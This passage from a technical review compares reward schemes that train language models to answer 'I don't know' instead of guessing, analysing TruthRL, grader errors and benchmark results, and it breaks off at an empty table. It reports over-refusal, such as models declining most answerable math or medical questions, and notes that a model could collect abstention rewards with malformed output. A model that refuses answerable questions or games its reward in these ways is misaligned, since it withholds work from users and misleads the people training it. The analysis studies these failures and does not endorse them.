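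| Medical, random labels | −0.25 | 39.0% | 40.0% | 21.0% | 49% |
| Medical, random labels | 0 | 13.0% | 14.0% | 73.0% | 48% |
| Medical, R-Tuning labels | −0.5 | 48.0% | 46.0% | 4.0% | 51% |
| Medical, R-Tuning labels | −0.25 | 47.0% | 45.0% | 8.0% | 51% |
| Medical, R-Tuning labels | 0 | 47.0% | 46.0% | 7.0% | 51% |

Both preparations solved the sampling problem on mathematics, where models had stopped abstaining without them. At the same abstention reward of −0.5, random labels led to more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than R-Tuning labels, the opposite of what Jha and colleagues had expected. They attribute this to the higher rate of "I don't know" after the R-Tuning stage, about 60% of responses compared with about 30% after the random one, and say GRPO could not undo its effects.

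Their figures support only part of this explanation. With an abstention reward of −0.95, GRPO reduced abstention to 5.4%, but the model got only 25% of the problems right, compared with 46% before any training. Too many refusals can't explain that loss, so the supervised stage seems to have damaged the model's mathematics as well. On the medical questions, the model with R-Tuning labels rarely abstained. Its truthfulness score was also higher than that of the model with random labels at each reward in the table, though sometimes only slightly. Random labels therefore had an advantage only in mathematics.

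Jha and colleagues also say that random labels halved the wrong answers on mathematics while lowering accuracy by about ten points, but they are comparing the prepared model with the untrained one. Compared with GRPO alone, wrong answers fell by 8 points and correct answers by 31, which is an improvement only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 3.9 times the reward for a correct one. The two runs also had different abstention rewards, but the prepared model's was lower, which should have made it abstain less.

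On the medical questions, random labels produced many abstentions without making the remaining answers more reliable. As the abstention reward rose from −0.25 to 0, the abstention rate went from 21% to 73%, but conditional accuracy stayed at about 48%, its level before training. The model apparently declined questions it could answer about as often as those it could not.

These comparisons are imprecise. Jha and colleagues describe a test set of about 100 questions, although some of the percentages imply a larger one. With 100 questions, a rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 10 points, and the conditional accuracy at 73% abstention is based on about 27 answers. Chance is unlikely to explain the large differences on mathematics, but it could explain the difference between 47% and 39% correct on the medical questions.

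Other projects use the supervised stage more sparingly. *Abstain-R1* (2026) used roughly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions so that neither kind of response would dominate. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) taught a response format in which the model first judges whether a question is answerable and then either solves it or abstains. It then used GRPO to improve the abstention decision. Both papers deal with questions that lack necessary information, so the correct label does not depend on what a particular model knows.

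Supervised examples of abstention are not always necessary, even on mathematics. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of the same benchmark, after only 20 steps of reinforcement learning to teach it the answer format. With λ = 1, the model abstained on 6% of problems by the end of training. Its prompt stated the rewards and told it to decide whether to solve or abstain. Both the model and the penalty differed from those of Jha and colleagues, so we can't tell from this comparison which change kept the model abstaining.

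### When the grader rejects correct answers

Once the model produces abstentions, the outcome of training depends on how the grader judges the answers it does attempt. Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with the ternary reward and two different graders. With a language model as grader, it reached a truthfulness score of 37.2 on CRAG, answering 19.4% of questions wrongly and declining 24%. With a simple rule-based grader, it scored −3.6 and answered 3.6% of questions wrongly, which implies that it got almost nothing right and abstained on about 96%.

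Wei and colleagues give an example of language-model grading that suggests what may have gone wrong. Asked how many times the singer Lizzo has won the Grammy for Album of the Year, the model answered "0". The reference answer is a sentence stating that she has never won it. The language-model grader marked the response correct, but a program that looks for matching text would reject it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of mathematics training in which over 38% of the responses that a rule-based grader marked wrong were correct.

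Such mistakes make the model look less accurate than it is. Suppose a grader accepts 50 of 100 answers, but 19 of the 50 it rejects (38%) are correct. The model is then right 69% of the time but appears to be right only 50% of the time, so at λ = 1, answering earns no more on average than abstaining.

Cai and colleagues describe grader errors with two probabilities: ρ₀, the chance of accepting a wrong answer, and ρ₁, the chance of rejecting a correct one. If the model is right with probability p, its apparent success rate is

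(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁) · p + ρ₀.

Their analysis covers rewards of 1 and 0. There, as long as ρ₀ + ρ₁ is below 1, a correct answer still earns more on average than a wrong one, so the errors weaken the training signal without reversing it. A ternary reward is more fragile because an abstention earns a fixed amount that these errors don't reduce. If the grader never accepts wrong answers, answering beats abstaining only when

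p(1 − ρ₁) > λ / (1 + λ).

Even a model that is always right would get more reward by abstaining once ρ₁ exceeds 1/(1 + λ). That limit is 50% at λ = 1 but only 9% at λ = 10, so a harsher penalty requires a more accurate grader.

Llama was close to the break-even confidence when TruthRL training began. With search results it got 48.8% of CRAG questions right and 43.5% wrong, so a grader that rejected just over 5% of its correct answers would have made the average reward for answering negative. Answering would still have been the better choice on questions it knew well. An accuracy near zero suggests either that the grader rejected far more correct answers or that abstention spread from some questions to others through shared parameters. Wei and colleagues don't report the grading program's rules or error rate, so false rejections are a likely but unproven explanation.

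Language-model graders can make the opposite mistake and accept wrong answers. Cai and colleagues cite tests in which such graders accepted 35% to 66.8% of wrong answers that opened with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step. False acceptances raise the apparent success rate and increase the expected reward for guessing.

The grader must also recognise abstentions, which is easiest when the prompt fixes their wording. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) accepts only the exact reply "IDK". Graders make more errors when the wording is free. Moon checked two graders against labels settled by blind review for 240 replies. A language model agreed with 97.1% of the labels, and a program that matched answers to a list and looked for abstention phrases in the first sentence agreed with 83.8%. Moon used these graders for evaluation, but in training a missed abstention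 would receive the penalty for a wrong answer.

### Malformed responses

Some responses are neither answers nor abstentions. The model may leave out the tags that mark its final answer, omit part of the solution, or reach the length limit while still reasoning. When Mohamadi and colleagues began training Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles, it hit the 4,096-token limit on about 90% of hard puzzles and 25% of easy ones. A malformed response needs a lower reward than an abstention, or the model can earn the abstention reward by writing anything.

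*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* counts empty and truncated replies as wrong answers, but adds −0.5λ to the usual −λ, for a total of −1.5λ. Mohamadi and colleagues scale the extra penalty with λ so that it still matters when λ is large. At λ = 20, a well-formed wrong answer earns −20 and a malformed one −30. With a fixed extra penalty of half a point, they would earn −20 and −20.5, leaving little incentive to produce a well-formed response.

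The format penalty also affects abstention, because malformed responses lower the group average. In a group at λ = 1 with one correct answer, one abstention and six truncated responses, the rewards add up to −8 and average −1, so without division by the standard deviation the abstention has an advantage of 1. Without the truncated responses, the average would be 0.5 and the abstention's advantage −0.5. The update therefore reinforces abstention because the other six responses were cut off, even if their unfinished reasoning was heading towards the right answer.

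Some of the abstention on hard puzzles may therefore reflect the length limit as well as doubt about the answer, especially since the prompt told the model to abstain if it could not finish in time. Mohamadi and colleagues found that responses got shorter during training and that abstention behaviour shifted as format errors approached zero. The timing is consistent with the model replacing unfinished solutions with "I don't know", but learning to reason more briefly would also remove format errors.

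## Measured results against binary rewards and other baselines

Wei and colleagues tested TruthRL on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. They trained both on CRAG, then evaluated them on CRAG and three other sets of factual questions. Questions in NaturalQuestions require a single fact, those in HotpotQA require facts from more than one document, and those in MuSiQue require a chain of several steps. The models answered from memory in one condition and with retrieved documents in the other. The documents were up to 50 web pages per question for CRAG and came from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia for the other sets. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, graded each response against a reference answer.

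There were five main baselines:

- Prompting uses the original model, with a prompt that allows "I don't know".
- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the reference answers, including those it has no way of knowing.
- R-Tuning does the same, but with "I don't know" as the answer to out-of-knowledge questions.
- Rejection sampling fine-tuning (RFT) is the variant of R-Tuning that trains the model on its own reasoning.
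- The binary baseline uses GRPO as TruthRL does, but with the binary reward.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, then the percentage of wrong ones, averaged over the four test sets. The remaining responses are abstentions.

| Method | Qwen, memory | Llama, memory | Qwen, documents | Llama, documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 22.7 / 61.4 | 32.1 / 53.1 | 38.6 / 46.5 | 37.7 / 54.1 |
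| Supervised fine-tuning | 21.3 / 78.7 | 24.8 / 75.2 | 40.9 / 59.1 | 41.1 / 58.9 |
| RFT | 23.8 / 48.4 | 31.7 / 56.8 | 41.1 / 30.2 | 37.7 / 53.5 |
| R-Tuning | 9.8 / 11.3 | 19.9 / 33.5 | 37.7 / 35.6 | 40.1 / 48.8 |
| Binary reward | 28.6 / 70.6 | 36.7 / 63.3 | 47.9 / 50.1 | 52.2 / 47.7 |
| Ternary reward | 18.6 / 12.9 | 31.0 / 20.5 | 37.6 / 14.6 | 44.4 / 18.8 |

With documents and the binary reward, Llama got 52.2% of questions right and 47.7% wrong, so it almost never abstained. With the ternary reward, it got 44.4% right and 18.8% wrong, and abstained on the other 36.8%. Changing the reward for abstention therefore reduced wrong answers by 28.9 points and correct answers by 7.8 points, or 3.7 fewer wrong answers for each correct answer lost. Accuracy on the questions Llama answered rose from 52% to 70%.

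Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. The two models tie when the equivalent penalty λ is 7.8/28.9, or 0.27, and the ternary model is better at any higher penalty. In the other three settings, the ternary reward avoided between 3.4 and 7.5 wrong answers for each correct answer lost. The rate was higher when the models answered from memory, because the binary models gave more wrong answers that could be removed.

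The ICML version of the paper reports larger headline gains than the 2025 preprint from the same results. The preprint reports a 28.9-point reduction in hallucinations and a 21.1-point gain in truthfulness, which are the differences between the ternary and binary rewards for Llama with documents. The ICML version reports reductions of up to 40.1 points and gains of up to 43.4, which match the differences between TruthRL and supervised fine-tuning, the weakest baseline in the same setting. The preprint's comparison is more informative because only the reward changes.

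The ICML version also adds two older reinforcement-learning methods as baselines. RLHF uses a reward learned from human preferences, and RLKF was designed to teach models to refuse questions they cannot answer. Wei and colleagues report that both led to more truthful responses than prompting and supervised fine-tuning, but were worse than TruthRL at balancing accuracy with avoiding wrong answers.

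The TruthRL paper also says that its method improves accuracy. Compared with the original model, average accuracy rose only for Llama with documents, from 37.7% to 44.4%. It fell by 1.0 to 4.1 points in the other three settings. The binary reward raised accuracy in all four.

### The exchange on each test set

The average conceals large differences between the test sets. These are the figures for Llama with documents:

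| Test set | Binary: correct / wrong | Ternary: correct / wrong | Ternary: abstained | Wrong answers avoided per correct answer lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 60.3 / 39.5 | 56.6 / 19.4 | 24.0 | 5.4 |
| NaturalQuestions | 59.5 / 40.5 | 53.7 / 24.9 | 21.4 | 2.7 |
| HotpotQA | 62.9 / 37.0 | 52.3 / 14.9 | 32.8 | 2.1 |
| MuSiQue | 26.1 / 73.7 | 15.0 / 15.9 | 69.1 | 5.2 |

Half of the average reduction in wrong answers comes from MuSiQue, where the binary model was wrong on almost three questions in four. Without MuSiQue, the ternary reward reduces wrong answers by 19.3 points and correct answers by 6.7 points, so it avoids 2.9 wrong answers for each correct answer lost, down from 3.7 with MuSiQue included.

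The ternary model abstained selectively. On CRAG, its rate of correct answers was only 3.7 percentage points lower than the binary model's, while its rate of wrong answers was 20.1 points lower. Withholding a random 24% of the binary model's answers would have lowered the correct rate by about 14 points and the wrong rate by about 9.

The skill transferred to the other test sets, though not completely. Llama was not trained on MuSiQue, yet it abstained on 69% of those questions and on only 21% of NaturalQuestions. But the answers it gave were less reliable than on CRAG. With documents, its conditional accuracy was 74% on CRAG, 68% on NaturalQuestions and 49% on MuSiQue. Without documents, Qwen's conditional accuracy fell from 74% on CRAG to 48% on NaturalQuestions.

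*KARL*, a 2026 paper that proposes a different reward, repeated the comparison between binary and fixed ternary rewards and got a less favourable result for the ternary reward. The binary reward again improved accuracy, including on tasks unlike the training data, and eliminated abstention. But with fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1, the values TruthRL uses, the model often ended up abstaining on every question. Using those three values is therefore not enough to ensure the same trade-off as in TruthRL.

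### Hard questions, comparisons and arithmetic

Wei and colleagues looked separately at CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly. When given documents, the Llama model trained with the ternary reward abstained on 84.5% of these questions and answered the other 15.5% wrongly. The models trained with supervised fine-tuning or binary rewards answered nearly all of them wrongly.

Part of that 84.5% comes from how the questions were chosen. Almost no method got them right, so the set leaves out most of the questions TruthRL answered correctly, which raises its abstention rate. On the full CRAG test, TruthRL did not give a correct answer to 43.4% of questions. It abstained on 24.0% of all questions, or 55% of those it did not get right. The right comparison for 84.5% is therefore 55%, not 24.0%. The difference is still large, so the model did abstain more on questions that were also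 hard for the other methods.

CRAG also contains comparison questions, such as which of two named things is larger, where guessing is easy because the question names the candidates. On these questions, the original Llama got 49.5% right and 39.8% wrong, while TruthRL got 68.9% right and 16.5% wrong. The abstention rate hardly changed, rising from 10.7% to 14.6%, so most of the improvement came from answering more questions correctly.

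The reward gives little reason to abstain on questions with two candidate answers. A random guess is right half the time, and at λ = 1 the break-even confidence is also 50%, so guessing earns the same average reward as "I don't know". Any information favoring one candidate makes answering the better choice. The percentages are also consistent with a set of only 103 questions, which would give each a margin of error of up to about 10 points. The 19-point gain in accuracy is too large to dismiss as chance, but the published comparison has no row for a binary reward, so the gain could come entirely from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the third reward value.

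GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was the test furthest from the training data. Training on factual questions could have taught the model to refuse these problems too.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 83.0% | 16.3% | 0.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 16.3% | 83.7% | 0% |
| RFT | 79.5% | 19.6% | 0.9% |
| R-Tuning | 2.4% | 6.4% | 91.3% |
| Ternary reward | 84.6% | 12.7% | 2.7% |

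R-Tuning made the model decline 91.3% of the math problems, most of which the original model could solve. TruthRL declined 2.7% and kept its accuracy. Supervised fine-tuning never abstained and got 83.7% wrong. Both R-Tuning and supervised fine-tuning probably did badly because they train on short reference answers with no reasoning, and a model that stops working through a problem will usually get it wrong. RFT, which trains on reasoning, lost only 3.5 points. R-Tuning's collapse may therefore be due as much to the form of its training examples as to their labels.

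### Model size, training method and grader

Wei and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The table shows each model's results on CRAG with documents, before and after training with the ternary reward. The accuracies are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Correct, before → after | Wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.0% → 48.9% | 45.1% → 21.5% |
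| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.1% → 38.1% | 45.4% → 16.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.0% → 50.4% | 38.4% → 17.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.8% → 56.6% | 43.5% → 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 56.2% → 58.2% | 27.1% → 18.2% |

All five models started with between 27% and 45% of answers wrong and ended with between 16% and 22% wrong. The largest model started with the fewest errors and improved the least, by 8.9 points. Only one model had more than 8 billion parameters, so this is weak evidence about larger models.

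The size comparison has no binary runs either, and they matter for interpreting the Llama 3.1 8B result. That model's truthfulness score rose from 5.3 to 37.2 with the ternary reward, but the binary reward alone raised it to 20.8, so about half of the gain over the original model came from reinforcement learning for accuracy.

Wei and colleagues also compared GRPO, an online method in which the model keeps generating new responses as it changes, with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), an offline method that trains on a fixed set of response pairs. DPO makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the other. For out-of-knowledge questions, they paired "I don't know" as the preferred response with a wrong answer. For all other questions, the preferred response was a correct answer. They also tried an iterative version of DPO that built new pairs from the latest model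 after each round.

DPO raised Llama's average truthfulness score with documents from −16.4 to −10.1. Iterative DPO reached −4.4, −0.1 and 12.6 in its first three rounds, then fell to −2.0 in the fourth. TruthRL scored 25.6. Refreshing the DPO pairs helped for three rounds, which fits the TruthRL paper's view that training on fresh responses helps. However, the DPO pairs use the same strict out-of-knowledge labels as R-Tuning, so they favour abstention on far fewer questions than TruthRL's reward does, which may explain some of TruthRL's lead.

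Wei and colleagues also tried rewarding the quality of the reasoning along with the answer, as judged by a language model. Outcome rewards alone had raised the reasoning score on CRAG from 50.2 to 56.6. Adding a separate reasoning reward raised it to 59.1 but lowered truthfulness from 37.2 to 36.1. Two other ways of combining the rewards lowered both scores. Their variant that rewards abstention more on out-of-knowledge questions did not improve on the plain ternary reward.

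A result that depends on a language model's grading may reflect that model's biases. As a check, two other models, Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma 3 27B, regraded the CRAG responses. TruthRL scored between 35.6 and 39.7 with the three graders and led the next-best method, R-Tuning, by more than 20 points each time, so the choice of grader does not explain the lead. However, all three graders use the same reference answers, so an error in those would affect every grader's results.

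### Whether the score favours the method

TruthRL's reward and its main evaluation score use the same three values, so the comparison favours it. A program that always printed "I don't know" would score zero, which is higher than 17 of the 20 baseline averages in this section's first results table, including those of every baseline that answered from memory.

The same program beats TruthRL on MuSiQue in every setting. With Qwen, TruthRL scored −1.7 there from memory and −0.6 with documents. With Llama, it scored −7.7 from memory and −0.9 with documents. It also scored −1.6 on NaturalQuestions with Qwen from memory. In all five cases more than half of the attempted answers were wrong (66% for Llama and 60% for Qwen on MuSiQue from memory, and about 52% in the other three), so the model would have scored higher by withholding them all.

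To address the concern about scoring, Wei and colleagues recalculated the CRAG scores for Llama with documents, counting each abstention as −0.5, 0 or 0.5. The last two rows below are not in their comparison but follow from the same formula.

| Method | Abstention counts 0.5 | Abstention counts 0 | Abstention counts −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ternary reward | 49.2 | 37.2 | 25.2 |
| R-Tuning | 24.5 | 15.2 | 5.9 |
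| Prompting | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| RFT | −0.7 | −3.7 | −6.8 |
| Binary reward (calculated) | 20.9 | 20.8 | 20.7 |
| Always abstaining (calculated) | 50 | 0 | −50 |

TruthRL has the highest score of the five published methods at every abstention penalty. With a penalty of half a point, a program that refuses every question scores −50, far below TruthRL. On MuSiQue, a penalty of about a third of a point is enough to put TruthRL ahead of total refusal in all four settings. With no penalty, its losses to total refusal there are small.

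At the other end of the range the reply fails, since at a weight of 0.5 total refusal scores 50 and TruthRL 49.2.

The more serious gap is that the comparison has no row for the binary reward. When abstentions count −0.5, TruthRL's lead over the binary reward on CRAG, the benchmark it was trained on, shrinks from 16.4 points to 4.5. The binary model moves ahead on NaturalQuestions, 19.0 to 18.1, and scores higher on HotpotQA, 25.9 to 21.0. The claim that TruthRL scores highest under different weights therefore holds for the methods and test set in that comparison, but not against the binary baseline on two of the other three test sets.

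This reversal follows from the exchange rates. A weight of −0.5 is equivalent to a penalty of 0.33, but the ternary model scores higher only when the penalty exceeds 0.37 on NaturalQuestions and 0.48 on HotpotQA, the inverses of its exchange rates on those sets. At a penalty of 0.5 or more, it scores higher on all four sets. Someone who treats abstention as neutral and thinks a wrong answer is at least half as bad as a correct one is good should therefore prefer the ternary model in this setting.

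For Llama with documents, TruthRL gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than prompting, supervised fine-tuning, RFT and R-Tuning, so it ranks above them however the two are weighted. In the other settings, it usually gave fewer wrong answers but also slightly fewer correct ones. It never beat the binary reward on both measures, because the binary model always gave more correct answers.

A harder test would give the binary model another way to abstain. Wei and colleagues found that when the original Llama answers by majority vote over several samples, it makes fewer errors, gets more questions right and abstains more, without any training. Voting produces few abstentions from the binary model because it almost never says "I don't know", but a program could withhold its answer whenever the samples disagree. Comparing that system with TruthRL at equal abstention rates would show how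 much the ternary reward adds beyond what a model trained only for accuracy can achieve with voting, although voting would require more computation per answer.

### Declined and wrong answers in 2026 models

The ICML version includes a comparison with two OpenAI models from 2025, o3 and GPT-5. Llama 3.3 70B trained with TruthRL averaged 50.9% correct and 21.0% wrong over the four sets. GPT-5 had 65.1% correct and 28.3% wrong, and o3 had 66.7% and 32.7%. Llama gave fewer wrong answers than either OpenAI model, but GPT-5 had a higher truthfulness score than Llama, 36.8 against 29.9.

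AA-Omniscience, a more current source, is a benchmark of factual questions in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, launched it with the same weights as TruthRL's score: 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. Unlike TruthRL's, its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, so it measures how often a model answers instead of abstaining when it lacks the right answer. By that definition, Llama with documents averages 34% with the ternary reward and nearly 100% with the binary one.

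When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three frontier models scored above zero. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reports that Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39% each, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. These rates imply that Grok 4 answered about 39% of all questions wrongly and GPT-5 about 49%, because GPT-5 guessed more often.

Scores have since risen much higher. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), which dropped questions that had become too easy, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%.

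The top-scoring models behave quite differently. Fable's accuracy and net score imply that it got about 22% of questions wrong and left about 10% unanswered or only partly answered. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11%, which together with its net score implies about 59% correct, 5% wrong and 37% unanswered or partly answered. Its share of correct answers is about 9 points lower than Fable's, and its share of wrong answers is 17 points lower. Gemini ranks first on net score because that score penalises a wrong answer as much as it rewards a correct one. Fable would be the better model for a user who sets the penalty for a wrong answer below about 0.54 of the credit for a correct one.

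A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the new version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, 4%, but its net score is not among the top three, so its accuracy can be at most about 48%. On an earlier version, MiniCPM5-1B, with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1%. A model that small can answer only a fraction of the questions correctly, and it reaches 1% by declining nearly all the others.

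Readers can't tell from any of these scores how the models were trained, because a developer could reach the same balance with a ternary reward, a different reward or instructions in the prompt.

### A developer's published reward

At least one developer, Microsoft AI, has disclosed a reward of this kind. Its *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on a reasoning model of about a trillion parameters, describes a reward with five categories. A language model judges whether each response is correct and how confident it sounds. A confident correct answer gets the highest reward, a confident wrong answer gets the lowest, and abstention is treated as neutral, between the two. An unconfident correct answer gets less than a confident one, to discourage the model being trained from hedging everything.

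Rewards for confident answers and abstentions follow the same order as in TruthRL. The two extra categories cover hedged answers, which must be assigned to one of three classes under a ternary reward. Microsoft AI trained on established facts, obscure facts and questions with false premises, and used search to help prepare the reference answers in advance.

The report does not give the reward values for its five categories, and these determine whether a model ever benefits from hedging. In an invented example, confident answers earn 1 when right and −1 when wrong, and abstaining earns 0. If hedged answers earn 0.5 when right and −0.5 when wrong, hedging is never the best choice, because a confident answer earns more on average above 50% confidence and abstaining earns more below it. If a wrong hedged answer instead earns −0.2, hedging is the best choice between about 29% and 62% confidence.

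This reward's effect on the finished model is also unclear. Microsoft AI used it in training a helpfulness and safety specialist, then combined that model with two other specialists through supervised fine-tuning and a final round of reinforcement learning. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual recall, the combined model scored 31, against 29 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two models tied on both honesty benchmarks, at 98 on LongFact and 88 on TruthfulQA. These scores do not separate declined answers from wrong ones, and the account of the honesty training includes no comparison run with a binary reward.

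## How the chosen values change wrong answers and refusals

A developer who uses a ternary reward must choose the reward values. A higher equivalent penalty λ should make the model decline more questions and get fewer wrong. Three papers report training the same model several times with different values. Comparing the runs shows the size of both effects and how many correct answers are lost.

### Three abstention rewards on factual questions

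Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, keeping the rewards for correct and wrong answers at 1 and −1. Their binary baseline gave abstentions a reward of −1, which adds a fourth, lower value to the comparison. The questions came from CRAG, and the model could read retrieved documents. Training used GRPO with its division by the standard deviation, a batch size of 64 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The paper reports one result for each value and does not give the number of test questions. The shares of correct answers below are calculated from the published scores.

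| Abstention reward | λ | Break-even confidence | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Conditional accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (binary) | 0 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 60% |
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 68% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 76% |

Each increase in the abstention reward led to more abstentions and fewer wrong answers, but the loss of correct answers grew sharply. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 7.5 points and correct answers by only 1.1 points. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 reduced wrong answers by 3.6 points and correct answers by 6.1 points, which is worthwhile only if the equivalent penalty for a wrong answer is above 1.7.

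The model trained with 0.5 also answered more often than was optimal under its reward. Its break-even confidence was 75%, and 76% of its answers were right. Some of those answers must have been to questions it almost always gets right, so it must also have answered questions where its chance of being right was well below 75%. GRPO's division could have caused this by weakening the effect of penalties above 1, but a single run isn't enough to distinguish that from ordinary imperfect training.

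Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining. They argue that a negative reward leads to more hallucination and a positive one to excessive abstention. Their evidence is the truthfulness score, which was 37.2 for the model trained with a reward of 0, 30.8 with −0.5 and 34.7 with 0.5. But this score counts an abstention as 0, as did the reward used to train the highest-scoring model. The next table shows the scores recalculated with other weights for an abstention.

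| Abstention reward in training | Abstention counts −0.5 | Abstention counts 0 | Abstention counts 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (binary) | 20.7 | 20.8 | 20.9 |
| −0.5 | 23.1 | 30.8 | 38.5 |
| 0 | 25.2 | 37.2 | 49.2 |
| 0.5 | 17.9 | 34.7 | 51.6 |

When abstentions score 0.5, the model trained with that value ranks first. It also beats refusing every question, which would score 50. When abstentions score −0.5, the model trained with 0 still ranks first. It beats the model trained with −0.5 by only 2.1 points, even though that model was trained on this scoring rule. With one run per value, this gap may be due to chance.

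Among these four models, the one trained with a value of 0 is best when the equivalent penalty is between about 0.18 and 1.7. Below that range the binary model is best, and above it the model trained with 0.5 is best. So 0 is a reasonable default for someone who thinks a wrong answer is about as bad as a correct one is good, but the experiment doesn't show that it is the best value for everyone.

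### The same rewards on two models

Jha and colleagues trained Granite-3.3-2B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-4B on multiple-choice medical questions from MedMCQA, varying the abstention reward between −0.5 and 0.3. They used GRPO on about 8,000 questions for at most 500 steps, without any supervised training beforehand. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. They describe a test set of only about 100 questions.

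| Abstention reward | λ | Granite: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.6 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.86 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

Over the same range of rewards, Granite went from never abstaining to always abstaining, while Qwen's abstention rate reached only 41%. Part of the difference is that Qwen was more accurate. Without an option to abstain, it got 67.5% of the questions right, compared with 46.8% for Granite. An abstention reward of 0 puts the break-even confidence at 50%, which is above Granite's accuracy and well below Qwen's. A reward of 0.3 raises it to 65%, close to Qwen's accuracy.

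A model's average accuracy doesn't justify refusing every question, because some questions are easier than others. When the reward used to train the Granite model with an abstention value of 0.3 is rescaled so that an abstention earns 0, that model earned nothing on the test. The Granite model trained with an abstention value of 0 would have earned about 4 points per 100 questions on the same scale.

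Jha and colleagues conclude that abstention rewards from about −0.25 to 0.3 reduce wrong answers on multiple-choice questions without a severe loss of accuracy. But Granite lost two-thirds of its correct answers at a reward of 0 and all of them at 0.3.

Qwen's measured improvement depends on which untrained result is used for comparison. The paper uses the untrained model without an abstention option, which got 32.5% wrong. With that option, the untrained model got only 27.3% wrong. Compared with this second result, training with −0.5 or −0.25 left Qwen with fewer correct answers and more wrong ones, and training with 0 lowered correct answers by 10 points without changing wrong answers. Only the reward of 0.3 clearly reduced wrong answers, to 10.3%, and Qwen lost about one correct answer for each wrong one avoided. With about 100 test questions, chance could explain most of these differences,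 but probably not the reduction to 10.3%.

Supervised preparation can matter as much as the reward. With an abstention reward of 0, the Granite model prepared with R-Tuning labels abstained on 7% of these questions, compared with 78% without preparation. Raising the reward to 0.1 did not make the prepared model abstain more.

### Larger penalties on logic puzzles

Mohamadi and colleagues instead raised the penalty for a wrong answer, which let them test much higher break-even confidences. Their main experiment used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which every inhabitant of an island either always tells the truth or always lies. The model reads what each of five to seven inhabitants says and has to work out who lies. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B with Dr. GRPO on 80,000 puzzles, for 312 steps per run, and tested it on 10,000 others.

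With no penalty, the model got about 84% of the puzzles right and 16% wrong. At λ = 1 it got 77.5% right and abstained on 19.5%, which leaves 3% wrong or malformed. At λ = 10 it abstained on about a third of the puzzles and got fewer than 1% wrong. At λ = 20 it abstained on all of them.

The paper gives conflicting rates of wrong answers. Its main text reports less than 1% at λ = 10, while a plot caption in its appendix reports 10–15% for penalties of 10 or more. The caption can't be right, because the model trained at λ = 10 averages 0.559 points per puzzle when each wrong answer scores −20. If even 3% of its answers were wrong, it could average at most 0.37.

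Most of the reduction in errors had already happened at λ = 1, probably because of the puzzles themselves. A five-person puzzle has 32 possible solutions and a seven-person puzzle has 128, so a model that hasn't worked out the answer has almost no chance of guessing it, while one that has is usually right. If few puzzles fall between these cases, raising the break-even confidence from 50% to 83% rarely changes whether the model should answer.

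The run with λ = 0 needed slightly different training settings to keep its responses in the required format, apparently because the format penalty of 0.5λ is then zero. Comparisons among the other five runs therefore better isolate the effect of the penalty.

### Mathematics and medical questions

The same group ran two further sweeps with penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. For mathematics, they trained Qwen3.5-4B on 3,994 competition problems from the two hardest levels of the MATH benchmark and tested it on 2,538 others. For medicine, they trained Qwen3-1.7B on 25,600 MedMCQA questions. They tested it on 4,183 other MedMCQA questions and on 1,273 MedQA questions, which describe a patient's case at much greater length. Both sweeps used Dr. GRPO and batches of 256 questions, and the results are averages over 16 responses per question.

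| λ | Break-even confidence | MATH: correct / wrong / abstained | MedMCQA: correct / wrong / abstained | MedQA: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
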